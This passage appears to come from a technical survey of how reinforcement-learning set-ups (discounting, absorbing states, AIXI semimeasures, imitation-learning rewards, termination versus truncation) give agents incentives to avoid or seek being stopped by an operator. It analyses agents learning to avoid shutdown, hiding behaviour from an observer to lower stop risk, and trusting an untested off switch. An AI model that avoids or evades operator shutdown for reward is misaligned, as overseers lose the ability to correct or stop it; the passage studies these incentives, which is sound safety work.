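4. Continuity: if it prefers p to q and q to r, some mixture of p and r is better than q and another is worse.
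5. Irrelevance of unrealizable actions: it is indifferent between two policies that produce the same behaviour from the starting state.
6. Dynamic consistency: it ranks plans for the steps after an action in the same way before and after taking the action, as long as it does not yet know the next state.
7. Horizon continuity: if it follows one policy for n steps and then another, the utility approaches that of following the first policy for ever as n grows.

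The first four are the usual axioms of expected utility. They give the agent a numerical utility function, unique except for its zero point and its unit. Dynamic consistency then produces the discount. Fix a state s and an action a. Before acting, the agent has a utility for each plan that begins with a, and after acting, it has an expected utility for the rest of the plan. Both rank the plans in the same order, and two expected-utility functions that agree on the order of all lotteries can differ only by an added constant and a positive factor. Hence

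U(s, a then Π) = R(s,a) + Γ(s,a)·E[U(s′, Π)],

where Π is the policy after the first action. The constant R(s,a) acts as a reward, and the factor Γ(s,a) as a discount that may depend on the state and action.

This derivation doesn't involve termination, so a discount that varies with the action doesn't prove that the agent risks being stopped. Γ can exceed 1 for some actions, provided there is enough discounting in the long run, whereas a probability of survival can't. If someone fits discounts to an agent's choices and finds one of 1.05, at least part of it must come from the agent's preferences or from an error in the fit.

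The axioms also explain what is odd about the taxi's preferences under hard termination. Before the pickup, the taxi is indifferent between all plans for the onward journey because they have zero weight. Just after the pickup, it prefers routes with higher reward. This change violates dynamic consistency, which requires Γ to be positive. Soft termination avoids the conflict because its weight is positive. A real shutdown also avoids it, because an agent in an absorbing state has no later plans to rank. Pitis likewise represents the end of an episode as a terminal state that repeats forever.

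Pitis shows with an example that a constant γ cannot represent every set of preferences that satisfies the axioms. An agent walks forever along a cliff that has a low path worth 100, a middle path worth 0 and a high path worth 50. It can jump down to a lower path but cannot climb back up. Pitis also assigns utilities to some routes that combine these paths. A model with γ = 0.9 that matches the resulting optimal choices gives the high path a value of −30 and the middle path a value of −20, which puts them in the wrong order. A model with any other constant γ would also order them wrongly.

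A model with a constant γ can still reproduce the best policy and its value. Pitis's construction sets the reward for each action to

R(s,a) = U*(s,a) − γ·E[U*(s′)],

where U* is the utility of acting optimally, after taking action a first where one is given. We can apply this to the patient agent from the previous section, for which option A pays 1 with a hazard of 0.1 and option B pays 2 with a hazard of 0.5. Suppose there is also an option C, which pays 0.3 with a hazard of 0.1. Always choosing A is best and is worth 10. Choosing B once and then A is worth 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 7, so with γ = 0.9 the new reward for B is 7 − 9 = −2. The rewards for A and C stay at 1 and 0.3.

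| Policy | True value | Value in the constant-γ model |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 10 | 10 |
| Always C | 3 | 3 |
| Always B | 4 | −20 |

The constant-γ model identifies the best policy but ranks C above B, although B is better. It represents B's high risk of termination as a negative reward. Someone who only watched the agent choose A could not tell whether it was avoiding termination or avoiding B for another reason. The model would also be wrong if an engineer removed B's termination risk, because B's reward would still be −2.

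### Keeping the values finite

With a variable discount, some transitions can have a discount of 1, so we need another way to check that expected returns are finite. Fix a policy π and form its discounted transition matrix, whose entry for moving from s to s′ is

Σ π(a|s)·P(s′|s,a)·γ(s,a,s′), summed over the actions a.

For a patient agent that risks being stopped, the matrix entry in row s and column s′ is the chance of surviving a step from s and arriving in s′. In the matrix's nth power, the entries in row s sum to the chance that a run starting in s is still going after n steps. The spectral radius is the largest absolute value of the matrix's eigenvalues. If it is below 1 and there are finitely many states, the chance of survival shrinks geometrically, so the values are finite and well defined for any bounded rewards.

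Suppose a robot that doesn't discount future rewards faces a hazard of 0.2 whenever it leaves a yard for a shed, and none in the shed. If it alternates between the two, its matrix has an entry of 0.8 for yard to shed and 1 for shed to yard. The spectral radius is √0.8, or about 0.89, so the values are finite even though half of the robot's steps are safe. If the robot stays in the shed, the spectral radius is 1 and the values are no longer guaranteed to be finite.

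Stachurski and Zhang prove that their condition on the product of discount factors over n steps is equivalent to a spectral radius below 1. One of their examples, from a model of government spending, has a discount factor of 1.02 that persists with probability p at each step and otherwise drops permanently below 1. The values stay finite if 1.02 × p is below 1, which holds in the original model, where p is at most 0.82. *Perov's Contraction Principle and Dynamic Programming with Stochastic Discounting* (Toda, 2021) gives a shorter proof for finitely many outside states. Toda tracks a separate error in the estimated values for each outside state, rather than only the largest error, and shows that all of these errors shrink to zero.

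In both papers, the discount is driven by an outside process that no policy can influence, so one matrix is enough. When actions affect the discount, each policy has its own matrix, and Sargent and Stachurski's *Dynamic Programming* requires every one of these matrices to have a spectral radius below 1. White requires only that the policy being evaluated reach some transition with a discount below 1. Pitis derives long-run discounting for every fixed policy from the axioms, assuming finitely many states and a technical condition on the utilities.

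Checking policies one by one quickly becomes impractical. For example, ten states with three actions each give 3^10, or 59,049, deterministic policies. For a patient agent, a modeller can instead give every step a reward of 1 and look for the policy with the longest expected run. If that policy's expected run is finite from every state, then every other policy's expected run is finite too.

Treating a discount that the agent controls as an outside process can hide the problem. Suppose an engineer estimates the yard robot's discounts from logs of its patrols and gets a spectral radius of 0.89, which seems acceptable because it is below 1. But a planner that can choose the robot's route may keep it in the shed, where that estimate doesn't apply.

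The condition fails whenever a patient agent can bring its hazard to zero and keep it there. If the shed gives a reward of 1 per step, staying there has infinite value, which brings back the problem of comparing infinite totals. If the shed gives no reward, the total is zero, but the Bellman equation reduces to V = V, which any number satisfies, so an algorithm that starts with the wrong value for the shed may never correct it.

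A modeller can restore finite values by discounting future rewards slightly, adding a small hazard that no action removes, or limiting the length of the run. This choice largely determines the value of complete safety. For a reward of 1 per step, that value is 100 with β = 0.99, 1,000 with β = 1 and a remaining hazard of 0.001, and 500 with a limit of 500 steps. An estimate of how much the agent would give up for complete safety may therefore depend mostly on a number chosen to make the sum converge, so it is worth repeating the calculation with several values.

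### A hazard that depends on past conduct

So far the hazard has depended on the current transition, but a human observer may also remember what happened earlier. The Termination MDP of Tennenholtz and colleagues, described in the previous section, includes this memory through the hazard ρ(C − b), where C is the total cost of the agent's conduct so far and b is the observer's tolerance.

A self-driving car's location is no longer enough to work out its risk of termination, because the risk also depends on whether the car annoyed its passenger a minute ago. Tennenholtz and colleagues therefore enlarge the state from s to (s, C), where C is the total cost so far. Action a adds its cost c(s,a) to C. They prove that a policy that uses only the current state and the total can do as well as one that uses the entire history. In the enlarged state, the problem is an ordinary MDP with an absorbing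 state, or equivalently one with a discount of 1 − ρ(C − b).

The driving experiment uses b = 6. The passenger dislikes the car collecting coins, so each coin adds a cost of 1, which the passenger forgets after 30 decisions. With no coins, the hazard is about 0.0025 per step. One coin raises it to 0.0067, and if that coin kept counting for 30 steps, the chance of surviving them would fall from 93 to 82 per cent. With five coins, the hazard is 0.27, and the run has a 61 per cent chance of ending within three steps. A sixth coin then matters little to the agent because the run will probably end soon anyway. Under this model, an agent that knows the costs can have more reason to behave well at the start than after it has built up high costs.

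With the same numbers, the paper's slip over the zero-cost discount, noted in the previous section, would make a large difference. The correct discount is about 0.9975, at which a run without a time limit lasts about 404 steps on average. With the mistaken discount of 0.0025, the agent would ignore almost everything beyond its next reward. The paper's later formula for the discount correctly uses 1 − ρ(C − b).

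### Learning what makes the observer stop the run

The agent has to infer the costs from when the observer stops it. A step without a stop is also evidence, since it suggests that the total cost is low. Tennenholtz and colleagues choose the costs that make the observed stops and continuations most likely, with a penalty on extreme values. They prove that the error in an action's estimated cost, for a given state and time, shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of times the agent has tried that action in that state at that time. Learning is slow when the hazard is close to 0 or 1, because a change in cost then barely affects the chance of a stop.

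For problems with few states and actions, they give an algorithm whose total shortfall from the best policy grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, so the average shortfall per episode approaches zero. The algorithm deliberately assumes low costs where it has little data, which encourages the agent to try unfamiliar actions.

Their practical method, TermPG, uses neural networks and has three parts:

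1. Three networks estimate the cost of each state and action from recorded runs.
2. The agent receives an optimistic estimate of the recent total cost as part of its state.
3. The training algorithm uses a dynamic discount of 1 − ρ(C − b), calculated from that estimate, in place of a constant γ.

In the driving game, the agent changes lanes on a five-lane road and earns rewards for overtaking. In one version, the simulated passenger reacts to coins. For another, five people watched recorded driving and stopped it when it made them uncomfortable. A model trained on their 512 stops then simulated the passenger, so no human stopped the agent during its training. The team also used four MinAtar games, simplified versions of Atari games, with added hidden costs. In Breakout, for example, the observer disliked the paddle being at the edge of the screen.

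The table shows average rewards over five training runs, excluding any penalties a method added during training. The standard method is policy gradient with γ = 0.99, which adjusts the policy directly towards higher reward.

| Method | Driving, coins | Driving, human data | Space Invaders | Seaquest | Breakout | Asterix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.3 | 4.9 | 5.2 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
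| Standard with a fixed penalty for a stop | 5.9 | 7.4 | 7.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| TermPG | 8.7 | 8.3 | 9.7 | 1.4 | 8.2 | 1.0 |
| TermPG without the dynamic discount | 6.9 | 5.9 | 4.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

TermPG has the highest average score of these four methods in every game, but with five runs each, some of the differences are small compared with the variation. In Asterix, TermPG scored 1.0 ± 0.2 and the fixed penalty 0.9 ± 0.2. The improvement is much clearer in Breakout, where TermPG scored 8.2 ± 0.3 and the standard method 1.4 ± 2.8. TermPG took 67 per cent longer to train on average. Assuming the observer's memory was half or twice its real length made little difference in most games.

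The bottom row shows that the form of the discount matters in practice. Without the dynamic discount, the agent's scores fall in every game, even though it still receives the estimated total cost, which in theory is enough to find the best policy. A network with a memory of past steps could in theory work out the costs, but it did worse than the standard method in five of the six tests. Building the stopping risk into the value estimates seems to make the problem much easier to learn.

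Tennenholtz and colleagues present stops as a way for people to convey preferences that are hard to write down as a reward. They add that avoiding termination is aligned with maximising reward, since an agent that survives longer can collect more. In these games, the agent survives longer by driving or playing in a way the observer tolerates. But the equations depend only on the hazard, so if hiding the coins from the passenger lowered the hazard as much as avoiding them, the agent would gain just as much.

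### Which form to use

| Situation | Suitable form | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| No action affects the hazard, and it is constant | A constant γ | That the agent really has no influence |
| Different endings have different values, or the cause of the stop matters | Absorbing states | That γ does not count the same risk again |
| Every way into a state has the same chance of ending the run | A state-based discount | That the agent can't enter the state in some other way |
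| The chance of a stop depends on the action or the transition, and nothing counts afterwards | A transition-based discount | That the system really stops acting |
| The chance of a stop depends on past conduct | A state that includes the relevant history, with either of the two forms above | That the state includes everything the observer remembers |

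## Working out whether the agent avoids or seeks its end

We found earlier that lowering the hazard by Δ for one step is worth βΔ(E V(s′) − Z) to the agent. The agent therefore avoids a stop if the expected value of continuing, E V(s′), is greater than the stopping value Z, and seeks one if it is less.

The sign depends on the whole remaining run, so the next reward can be misleading. Suppose a robot has to climb five stairs to deliver a parcel and can't wait or turn back. It receives −1 for each stair and then 10 for the delivery, which ends the run, and Z is 0. Without discounting, continuing is worth 5 at the foot of the stairs, so the robot avoids a stop even though its next five rewards are negative. With β = 0.8, continuing is worth about −0.08 there, and the robot would do slightly better if someone stopped it. After one stair, continuing is worth 1.14, so the robot now avoids a stop.

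### Adding a constant to every reward

Suppose a programmer adds a constant c to every reward. In a run of T steps, a patient agent's total changes by cT, so each policy's expected total changes by c times its expected lifetime, E[T]. If termination is exogenous, E[T] is the same for every policy, so their ranking stays the same. This also holds for an impatient agent with discount factor β, whose expected return changes by c·E[1 + β + … + β^(T−1)]. If termination is controllable, expected lifetimes can differ between policies, and the constant can change which policy is best.

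The patient machine that receives 1 per step earns 10 on average with a hazard of 0.1 and 100 with a hazard of 0.01. If we subtract 2 from every reward, it receives −1 per step and the totals become −10 and −100, so it prefers the higher hazard. With a hazard of 0.1, it would accept an extra penalty of up to 9 for an action that is certain to stop it at the end of the current step.

A smaller shift can change the agent's choices before it changes the sign. Recall the patient agent that can choose between option A, with a hazard of 0.1, and option B, with a hazard of 0.5:

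| Constant added | A pays | Value of always A | B pays | Value of always B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| −0.75 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| −0.8 | 0.2 | 2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| −3 | −2 | −20 | −1 | −2 |

In the third row, both rewards are still positive, and the agent would still give up some reward for a lower hazard if nothing else changed. But it chooses the riskier option because the extra reward per step now outweighs the extra lifetime. In the last row, it would choose B even if B gave the same reward as A.

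Multiplying every reward by a positive number is harmless when Z is zero. Otherwise, the programmer has to multiply Z by the same number.

The training method can also introduce a constant, as *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. Some algorithms encourage exploration with a bonus for random behaviour, while others penalise a policy for departing from one that picks every action equally often. The two terms differ only by a constant, the logarithm of the number of actions, which usually makes no difference. But when the constant accrues only while the run survives, it becomes what the paper calls a "living cost". With four actions, the bonus averages between 0 and 1.39 per step before weighting, and the penalty term averages between −1.39 and 0, so the bonus gives the agent some reason to keep running and the penalty gives it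 some reason to stop.

### Shifting the stopping value as well

For an impatient agent, we can cancel the effect of the constant by adding c/(1 − β) to the stopping value. With Z included, the return of a run that stops after T steps is

R_0 + βR_1 + … + β^(T−1)·R_(T−1) + β^T·Z.

1. Adding c to every reward adds c(1 + β + … + β^(T−1)), which equals c(1 − β^T)/(1 − β).
2. Adding c/(1 − β) to Z adds β^T·c/(1 − β).
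3. The β^T terms cancel, so the return changes by c/(1 − β) in total, whatever T is.

The return of a run that never stops also changes by c/(1 − β), since the sum in step 1 then has infinitely many terms. Every trajectory's return, and therefore every policy's expected return, changes by the same amount. E V(s′) and Z both change by c/(1 − β), so the difference between them does not change.

For example, the machine with β = 0.9 and a hazard of 0.1 has a value of 5.26 when it receives 1 per step and Z is 0. If we subtract 2 from each reward, we have to subtract 20 from Z to keep the machine's incentives the same. Its value is then −14.74, which is still 5.26 more than the value of stopping. If we leave Z at 0, the machine's value is −5.26, so it seeks a stop.

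The amount c/(1 − β) is the value of receiving c at every step forever, so the rule is to add the constant to the absorbing state's reward too. This doesn't work for a patient agent, because an endless series of c has no finite total. A run's return changes by cT plus whatever we add to Z, and no single addition to Z can make this change the same for runs of different lengths. But if there is a time limit of N steps, the modeller can let the stopping value depend on time and add c for every unused step, which changes every run's return by cN.

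### Death as missing probability

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) analyses the same effect in AIXI, a theoretical agent that can learn any computable environment but that no real computer could run. At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives a percept (an observation and a reward). Its world model is a semimeasure, which means the probabilities it assigns to the possible percepts may add up to less than 1. AIXI needs semimeasures because it treats every program as a possible description of its environment, and no algorithm can identify in advance all the programs that will stop producing output.

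Martin and colleagues interpret the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying, much as Shapley treats missing transition probability in stochastic games as the chance that the game stops. Death means that no percept arrives. The agent then can't act again, because its policy chooses each action from a history that ends in a percept.

They also give a second definition, in which the agent enters a death state and receives the same percept forever. Their Theorem 5 proves that the two definitions give every policy the same value if the death state has a reward of zero. To convert the first kind of model into the second, we assign the missing probability to a new "death percept" that repeats forever once it appears. Histories without the death percept keep their old probabilities and rewards. In the other histories, every reward from death onward is zero, so the new terms add nothing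 to the value. An agent with a semimeasure as its world model therefore has a stopping value of zero, even though nobody explicitly set it.

The next two theorems are about an agent that knows the true environment. Both assume that at least one available action has a nonzero value.

- Theorem 7: if rewards are bounded and never negative, the agent does not take an action that leads to certain, immediate death. Such an action is worth 0. Some other action has a non-zero value, which must be positive, so the agent prefers it.
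- Theorem 8: if rewards are bounded and always negative, the agent takes an action that leads to certain, immediate death whenever one is available. Such an action is worth 0. Every other action carries some chance of a negative reward and no chance of a positive one, so it is worth less.

These theorems don't cover actions that carry only some risk. In the third row of the table above, all rewards are positive, but the agent still picks the option with a hazard of 0.5. For partial risks, the sign rule gives the direction only when the actions are otherwise alike.

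With rewards between 0 and 1, death is the worst possible outcome, and with rewards between −1 and 0 it is the best. Martin and colleagues find this surprising because shifting the rewards makes no difference in a standard set-up where the probabilities add up to 1. But even an ordinary MDP, where they do add up to 1, has the same problem if its absorbing state keeps a reward of zero while the other rewards shift. Martin and colleagues note that adding an explicit death state and setting its reward avoids the effect, which is the correction proved above. They also tentatively suggest using negative rewards deliberately, as a tripwire that would lead a sufficiently capable agent to terminate itself, and warn that such an agent would be dangerous in its own way.

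### What an agent learns from surviving

AIXI doesn't know the true environment and has to estimate its chance of death from experience. Martin and colleagues compare its belief in the true, risky environment with its belief in a safe version, which divides the probability of death among the percepts in proportion to their existing probabilities. They prove in Theorem 10 that the ratio of AIXI's belief in the risky environment to its belief in the safe one never rises, and that it falls whenever the agent survives a step that carried some risk of death.

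Suppose the true hazard is 0.1 per step and an agent begins by giving equal credence to a hazard of 0.1 and a hazard of zero. The probability of surviving n steps is 0.9^n under the risky hypothesis and 1 under the safe one. After the agent survives ten steps, its credence in the risky hypothesis has fallen to 26 per cent, and its estimated hazard is 0.026. After fifty steps, the estimate is about 0.0005. Only termination would be evidence for the risky hypothesis, and the agent can't update its beliefs after it is terminated.

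Theorem 11 extends this to AIXI's full set of hypotheses, if the true environment is computable. AIXI's estimated chance of death tends to zero along any sequence of actions it takes. If the actual chance of death is 0.1 at every step, hardly any run lasts long enough to get near this limit, so the result describes a trend among the runs that survive.

A mistaken belief about its hazard changes the size of an agent's survival incentive. With β = 0.9 and a reward of 1 per step, removing a hazard of 0.1 for one step is worth 0.47. An agent that estimates its hazard at 0.0005 would give up less than 0.005 of reward to remove it, even though the true hazard is still 0.1.

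Actions the agent never takes are an exception. Suppose one action is always safe and another means jumping off a cliff. AIXI always takes the safe action, after which the versions of the environment where jumping is risky and where it is safe predict exactly the same percepts, so its experience gives it no reason to shift its belief from one to the other. It can become certain that it will survive while still believing that the cliff would kill it. Similarly, an agent that has never provoked its operator can keep believing that the off switch works.

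### Missing probability as ignorance

In AIXI, missing probability arises because some hypotheses stop making predictions. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, argue that it is as natural to interpret this missing probability as ignorance about what comes next as it is to interpret it as a chance of death. They say they know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to coincide with a chance of death.

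On their reading, a semimeasure stands for a set of probability distributions, called a credal set. Each member of the set assigns the missing probability to possible continuations in a different way. The agent can compare policies by calculating each policy's expected return under the least favourable member of the set, using the Choquet integral, a generalisation of expected value. Wyeth and Hutter prove that if no reward is negative and zero is a possible reward, this gives the same values as the death reading. The worst continuation is then a reward of zero forever, which is what the death state gives.

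The two readings can disagree when zero is not a possible reward. In Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment, action 1 is safe and gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has a 50 per cent chance of termination, in which case the agent doesn't receive that step's reward. The weight on step t is 1/2^t, starting from t = 1. Under the death reading, they calculate a value of 1 for always choosing action 1 and 2/3 for always choosing action 2. They also note that the Choquet value of action 2 is higher. We calculated the other values in this table, including those for a third approach, normalisation, which rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1.

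| Treatment of missing probability | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 1, rewards lowered by 3 | Action 2, rewards lowered by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death with a value of zero | 1 | 0.67 | −2 | −0.33 |
| Ignorance, worst case | 1 | 1.33 | −2 | −1.67 |
| Normalisation | 1 | 2 | −2 | −1 |

Lowering the rewards reverses the agent's choice only under the death reading. Under the worst-case reading, the agent assumes that the missing probability leads to the lowest possible reward forever. That reward shifts along with all the others, so the agent's choice stays the same. An increase in missing probability alone never benefits this agent, because no continuation can be worse than the one it assumes. The same world model can therefore produce an agent that seeks termination under the death reading and avoids it under the worst-case reading, while a normalising agent ignores the risk.

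Wyeth and Hutter add that ignorance does not by itself justify assuming the worst, and that a well-founded normalisation might be better. In a model of shutdown, interpreting missing probability as death is appropriate if the modeller deliberately used it to represent an operator stopping the agent. If the probability is missing only because some hypotheses make no prediction, it is not evidence that the agent expects to be switched off.

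### Imitation agents that loop or quit

The same effect caused practical problems in imitation learning, where an agent learns from an expert's recorded behaviour without access to the true rewards. In adversarial imitation learning, a second network, called the discriminator, estimates the probability D that a given action in a given state came from the expert. The agent receives a reward based on D, so it earns more by behaving like the expert. There are several common formulas for this reward:

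- −log(1 − D), which is never negative;
- log D, which is never positive;
- log D − log(1 − D), which can have either sign.

The formulas all increase with D, but Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) showed in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that the choice of formula could determine whether the agent finished its task. This was because the usual implementations gave the end of an episode a value of zero.

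Their example has a start state, a middle state and a goal, which ends the run. The expert goes from start to middle to goal. Another agent goes from start to middle, back to start, to middle again and then to goal. The move from start to middle makes up half of each agent's moves, so the discriminator can't distinguish the two by that move and outputs D = 0.5. The move to the goal makes up half of the expert's moves and a quarter of the other agent's, so D = 2/3. The expert never moves from middle to start, so D = 0 for that move.

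With the first formula and natural logarithms, the rewards are 0.693 for moving from start to middle, 1.099 for moving to the goal and 0 for going back. (The paper gives 0.3 and 0.477 because it uses base-10 logarithms, which only rescales the rewards.) With γ = 0.99, the returns are:

- expert: 0.693 + 0.99 × 1.099 = 1.78;
- one loop, then the goal: 0.693 + 0 + 0.99² × 0.693 + 0.99³ × 1.099 = 2.44;
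- looping forever: 0.693/(1 − 0.99²) = 34.8.

The agent earns more by going back than by copying the expert. The expert's route would be better only if the reward for the first move were less than about 2 per cent of the reward for the last, and here it is 63 per cent. The figure for looping forever assumes fixed rewards, but in real training the discriminator keeps changing. The example still shows that the expert's behaviour is not the best response to these rewards.

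Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, call this survival bias. They show that it can arise even with a perfect discriminator. If the discriminator gives a fixed positive reward for every expert action and zero for any other, looping just before the goal earns at least as much return as finishing whenever γ is 0.618 or more. They call the opposite problem termination bias. When every reward is negative, the agent looks for the quickest way to end the run, whether or not that completes the task.

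Survival bias can also make a method look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues replaced the discriminator with a constant output of 0.5, so the agent received the same positive reward at every step and learned nothing from the expert. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose run ends if it falls, the agent still reached about a third of the expert's score, more than it got by directly copying the expert's actions. Survival bias hurt performance on two tasks in which a simulated robot arm had to reach a block or push one block next to another as quickly as possible. With the −log(1 − D) reward and 600 human demonstrations, the agent failed completely.

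Kostrikov and colleagues point out that the third formula doesn't avoid the problem. Early in training, the discriminator easily recognises the agent's clumsy behaviour, so most rewards are negative and the agent often learns to end the run early.

### Learning a reward for the end

Kostrikov and colleagues fixed this by letting the discriminator learn a reward for the absorbing state too. They added the absorbing state to the end of every expert and agent run, and marked it with an extra input so the discriminator could recognise it. If the learned reward there is r_a, the stopping value becomes r_a/(1 − γ) instead of zero. A bias that raises or lowers all the learned rewards equally then also affects the absorbing state, so it cancels as in the proof above.

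In the three-state example, suppose the absorbing state also has D = 0.5 and the other rewards stay the same. Its reward is then 0.693 per step, and Z is 69.3. The expert's return is now 69.7. Looping once before reaching the goal gives 69.0, and looping forever still gives 34.8, so finishing promptly is now the best policy.

With this change, the robot arm quickly learned to imitate the human demonstrations on both tasks. On average, the published algorithm also needed about a tenth as many interactions with the environment as earlier methods, but that improvement came mainly from reusing old experience.

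The fix has a weakness when a run can end in several ways. All endings share one absorbing state and therefore one stopping value, which can be much larger than any single reward. In the example, Z is 69.3 and the reward for the final move is 1.1, so an agent may gain little by choosing the right ending. Jena and colleagues tested this in five small grid worlds. In two of them, Empty and DoorKey, the run ends only when the agent reaches the goal. The other three also have wrong endings, such as opening a door of the wrong colour or touching lava. The table gives the share of attempts in which the agent completed the task, over three training runs.

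| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D), always positive | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| log D, always negative | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Constant negative reward, no demonstrations | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.65 |
| Learned absorbing-state reward | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| log D − log(1 − D), either sign | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

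In the Empty task, a constant penalty was enough for perfect success without demonstrations, because reaching the goal was the only way to end the run. In the GoToDoor task, any door ends the run but only the red one counts as success, and agents trained with the learned absorbing-state reward succeeded in 26 per cent of attempts. Jena and colleagues reimplemented this 2018 method with a different training algorithm, which may explain some of the shortfall.

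### How later imitation methods handle the bias

The formula that did best in the grid worlds failed on walking robots. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (Wang, 2021) compared eight reward formulas on six simulated control tasks, with scores scaled so that 1 roughly matches the expert. On Hopper and Walker2d, a two-legged robot, −log(1 − D) scored 1.01 and 1.07, while log D and the formula that allows either sign both scored about 0. The sign rule predicts this result, because a walking robot's run ends when it falls, so an incentive to prolong the run helps it learn to walk. Wang, however, considers the result a conflict with the 2018 findings. On HalfCheetah, where every run has the same length, all eight formulas scored about 1.1.

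However, a reason to survive was not always enough for a high score. Wang also tried a reward that always lies between 1 and e (about 2.72). Agents trained with it scored 0.56 on Hopper and about 0 on Ant, a four-legged robot.

A much larger comparison supports the explanation based on run length. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents with different combinations of settings. In five of their ten tasks, run lengths vary and longer runs tend to mean better behaviour. On these tasks, the always-positive reward did much better than the other rewards when the end of a run had a value of zero. Its advantage disappeared when the absorbing state had a learned reward. They conclude that an explicit absorbing state is crucial when run lengths vary.

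Some newer methods learn the value function directly, without a separate reward network, and several of them again set the value at the end to zero. *LS-IQ* (Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues, 2023) corrects this by setting the absorbing state's value to r/(1 − γ), where r is a fixed reward. Kostrikov and colleagues had tried the same formula with their learned rewards and found it much less stable than letting the algorithm learn the value step by step. LS-IQ can use the formula because its rewards don't change during training. *RAPID* (2025) adopts the LS-IQ approach for fast drone flight, where runs often end at a goal or in a collision.

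Others keep the absorbing state's value at zero and choose the sign of the rewards to suit the task. In *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026) fine-tune a large robot-control model on tasks that end when the robot succeeds. Positive rewards would give the robot a reason never to finish, so they subtract the highest reward in the demonstrations from every reward and cap the result so that it is always negative. The full method had a median success rate of at least 92 per cent on four of six simulated tasks, 80 per cent on putting away a mug and 27 per cent on assembling nuts. Negative rewards suit these tasks because only success puts the robot in the absorbing state. If dropping the mug also ended the run, the same rewards could give the robot a reason to drop it.

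## What a training algorithm teaches an agent about being stopped

An incentive in an agent's objective shapes the agent's behaviour only if that incentive changes the training updates. Agents trained on the same task with the same rewards can learn different things about the off switch, because their training programs may record the operator's stop differently.

### One update, two ways to record a stop

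Many algorithms learn through temporal-difference updates. After each step, the program moves its estimate of the current state's value part of the way towards a target, normally the reward plus γ times the estimated value of the next state. Using the next state's estimated value in the target is called bootstrapping.

Suppose an operator switches off a machine right after a step with a reward of 1. The discount factor is 0.9, and the next state has an estimated value of 10. The program can record the stop in two ways:

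- Termination means that nothing after the stop counts, so the target is 1.
- Truncation means that the run ended for reasons outside the task, so the program still counts the estimated value of continuing. The target is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10.

If the current estimate is 10 and each update moves it a tenth of the way toward its target, termination lowers it to 9.1 and truncation leaves it at 10.

Over many updates, this can change what the machine does. Suppose the action above leads to a stop one time in ten, while another gives a reward of only 0.8 but never leads to a stop. If the program records stops as terminations, always taking the first action is worth 5.26, as found earlier for β = 0.9 and a hazard of 0.1, and always taking the second is worth 8. The machine learns to give up a fifth of its reward per step to avoid the operator. If the program records stops as truncations, the values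 are 10 and 8, and the machine learns to take the first action despite the stops.

In the earlier formula, the survival incentive was proportional to E V(s′) − Z. Termination sets Z to zero. Truncation sets Z to the value of continuing, which makes the difference zero and removes the incentive. If the reward is −1 and the next state is worth −10, the target is −1 under termination and −10 under truncation, so treating the stop as termination makes it attractive to the agent.

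Truncation removes the incentive only if the estimate for the next state is accurate. Suppose the operator stops every run as soon as the machine enters a certain room. The machine never experiences what would follow, so nothing corrects a wrong estimate of the room's value. If the correct value is 10 but the estimate is 15, the target for entering is 14.5, and the machine learns to seek the room where it gets stopped. If the estimate is 5, the target is 5.5, and it learns to stay away. Some runs therefore have to continue past the usual stopping point to correct the estimate.

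### Time limits and the current convention

Researchers first studied this choice in detail for time limits, which most training programs use to restart the agent regularly. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) argue that if the limit is part of the task, the program should treat it as termination and include the remaining time in what the agent observes. If the limit exists only to make training more varied, they argue that the program should bootstrap from the last state.

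A time limit that no action can affect may look controllable to an agent that can't see the clock. In an example from Pardo and colleagues, an agent stays in its starting state for a whole episode of T steps. One in T of its visits to that state ends in termination, so each visit seems to carry a 1/T risk of termination. If the agent always moves away at once, the state seems to carry no risk. With a limit of 50 steps, training could therefore teach the agent that leaving the starting state removes a 2 per cent risk, although the episode ends at step 50 either way.

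In tests on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the agent learned to dive forward just before the end when the time limit was part of the task and it could observe the remaining time, because falling over would no longer reduce its reward. When the program instead bootstrapped at the limit, an agent trained on runs of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps.

Common software used to hide the distinction. Gym, a widely used library of training environments, returned a single signal, "done", at the end of every run. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* explains why version 0.26 and the library's successor, Gymnasium, return two signals instead. In July 2022, only one of the top four Google results for "DQN tutorial", a popular form of Q-learning, handled the two cases correctly. The present rule, in the Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits*,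 is

target = reward + γ × (1 − terminated) × value of the next state,

where "terminated" is 1 for a termination and 0 otherwise. Older code often has "done" in its place, which turns every time limit into a termination.

The rule doesn't settle whether to record an operator's stop as termination or truncation. Its examples of termination are task success, task failure and a robot falling down, and its examples of truncation are a time limit and a robot going out of bounds. A robot can usually avoid going out of bounds, so truncation isn't always outside the agent's control. Whoever writes the environment decides whether the operator's stop is part of the task, and that decision can create or remove a survival incentive.

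### Methods that use whole-run returns

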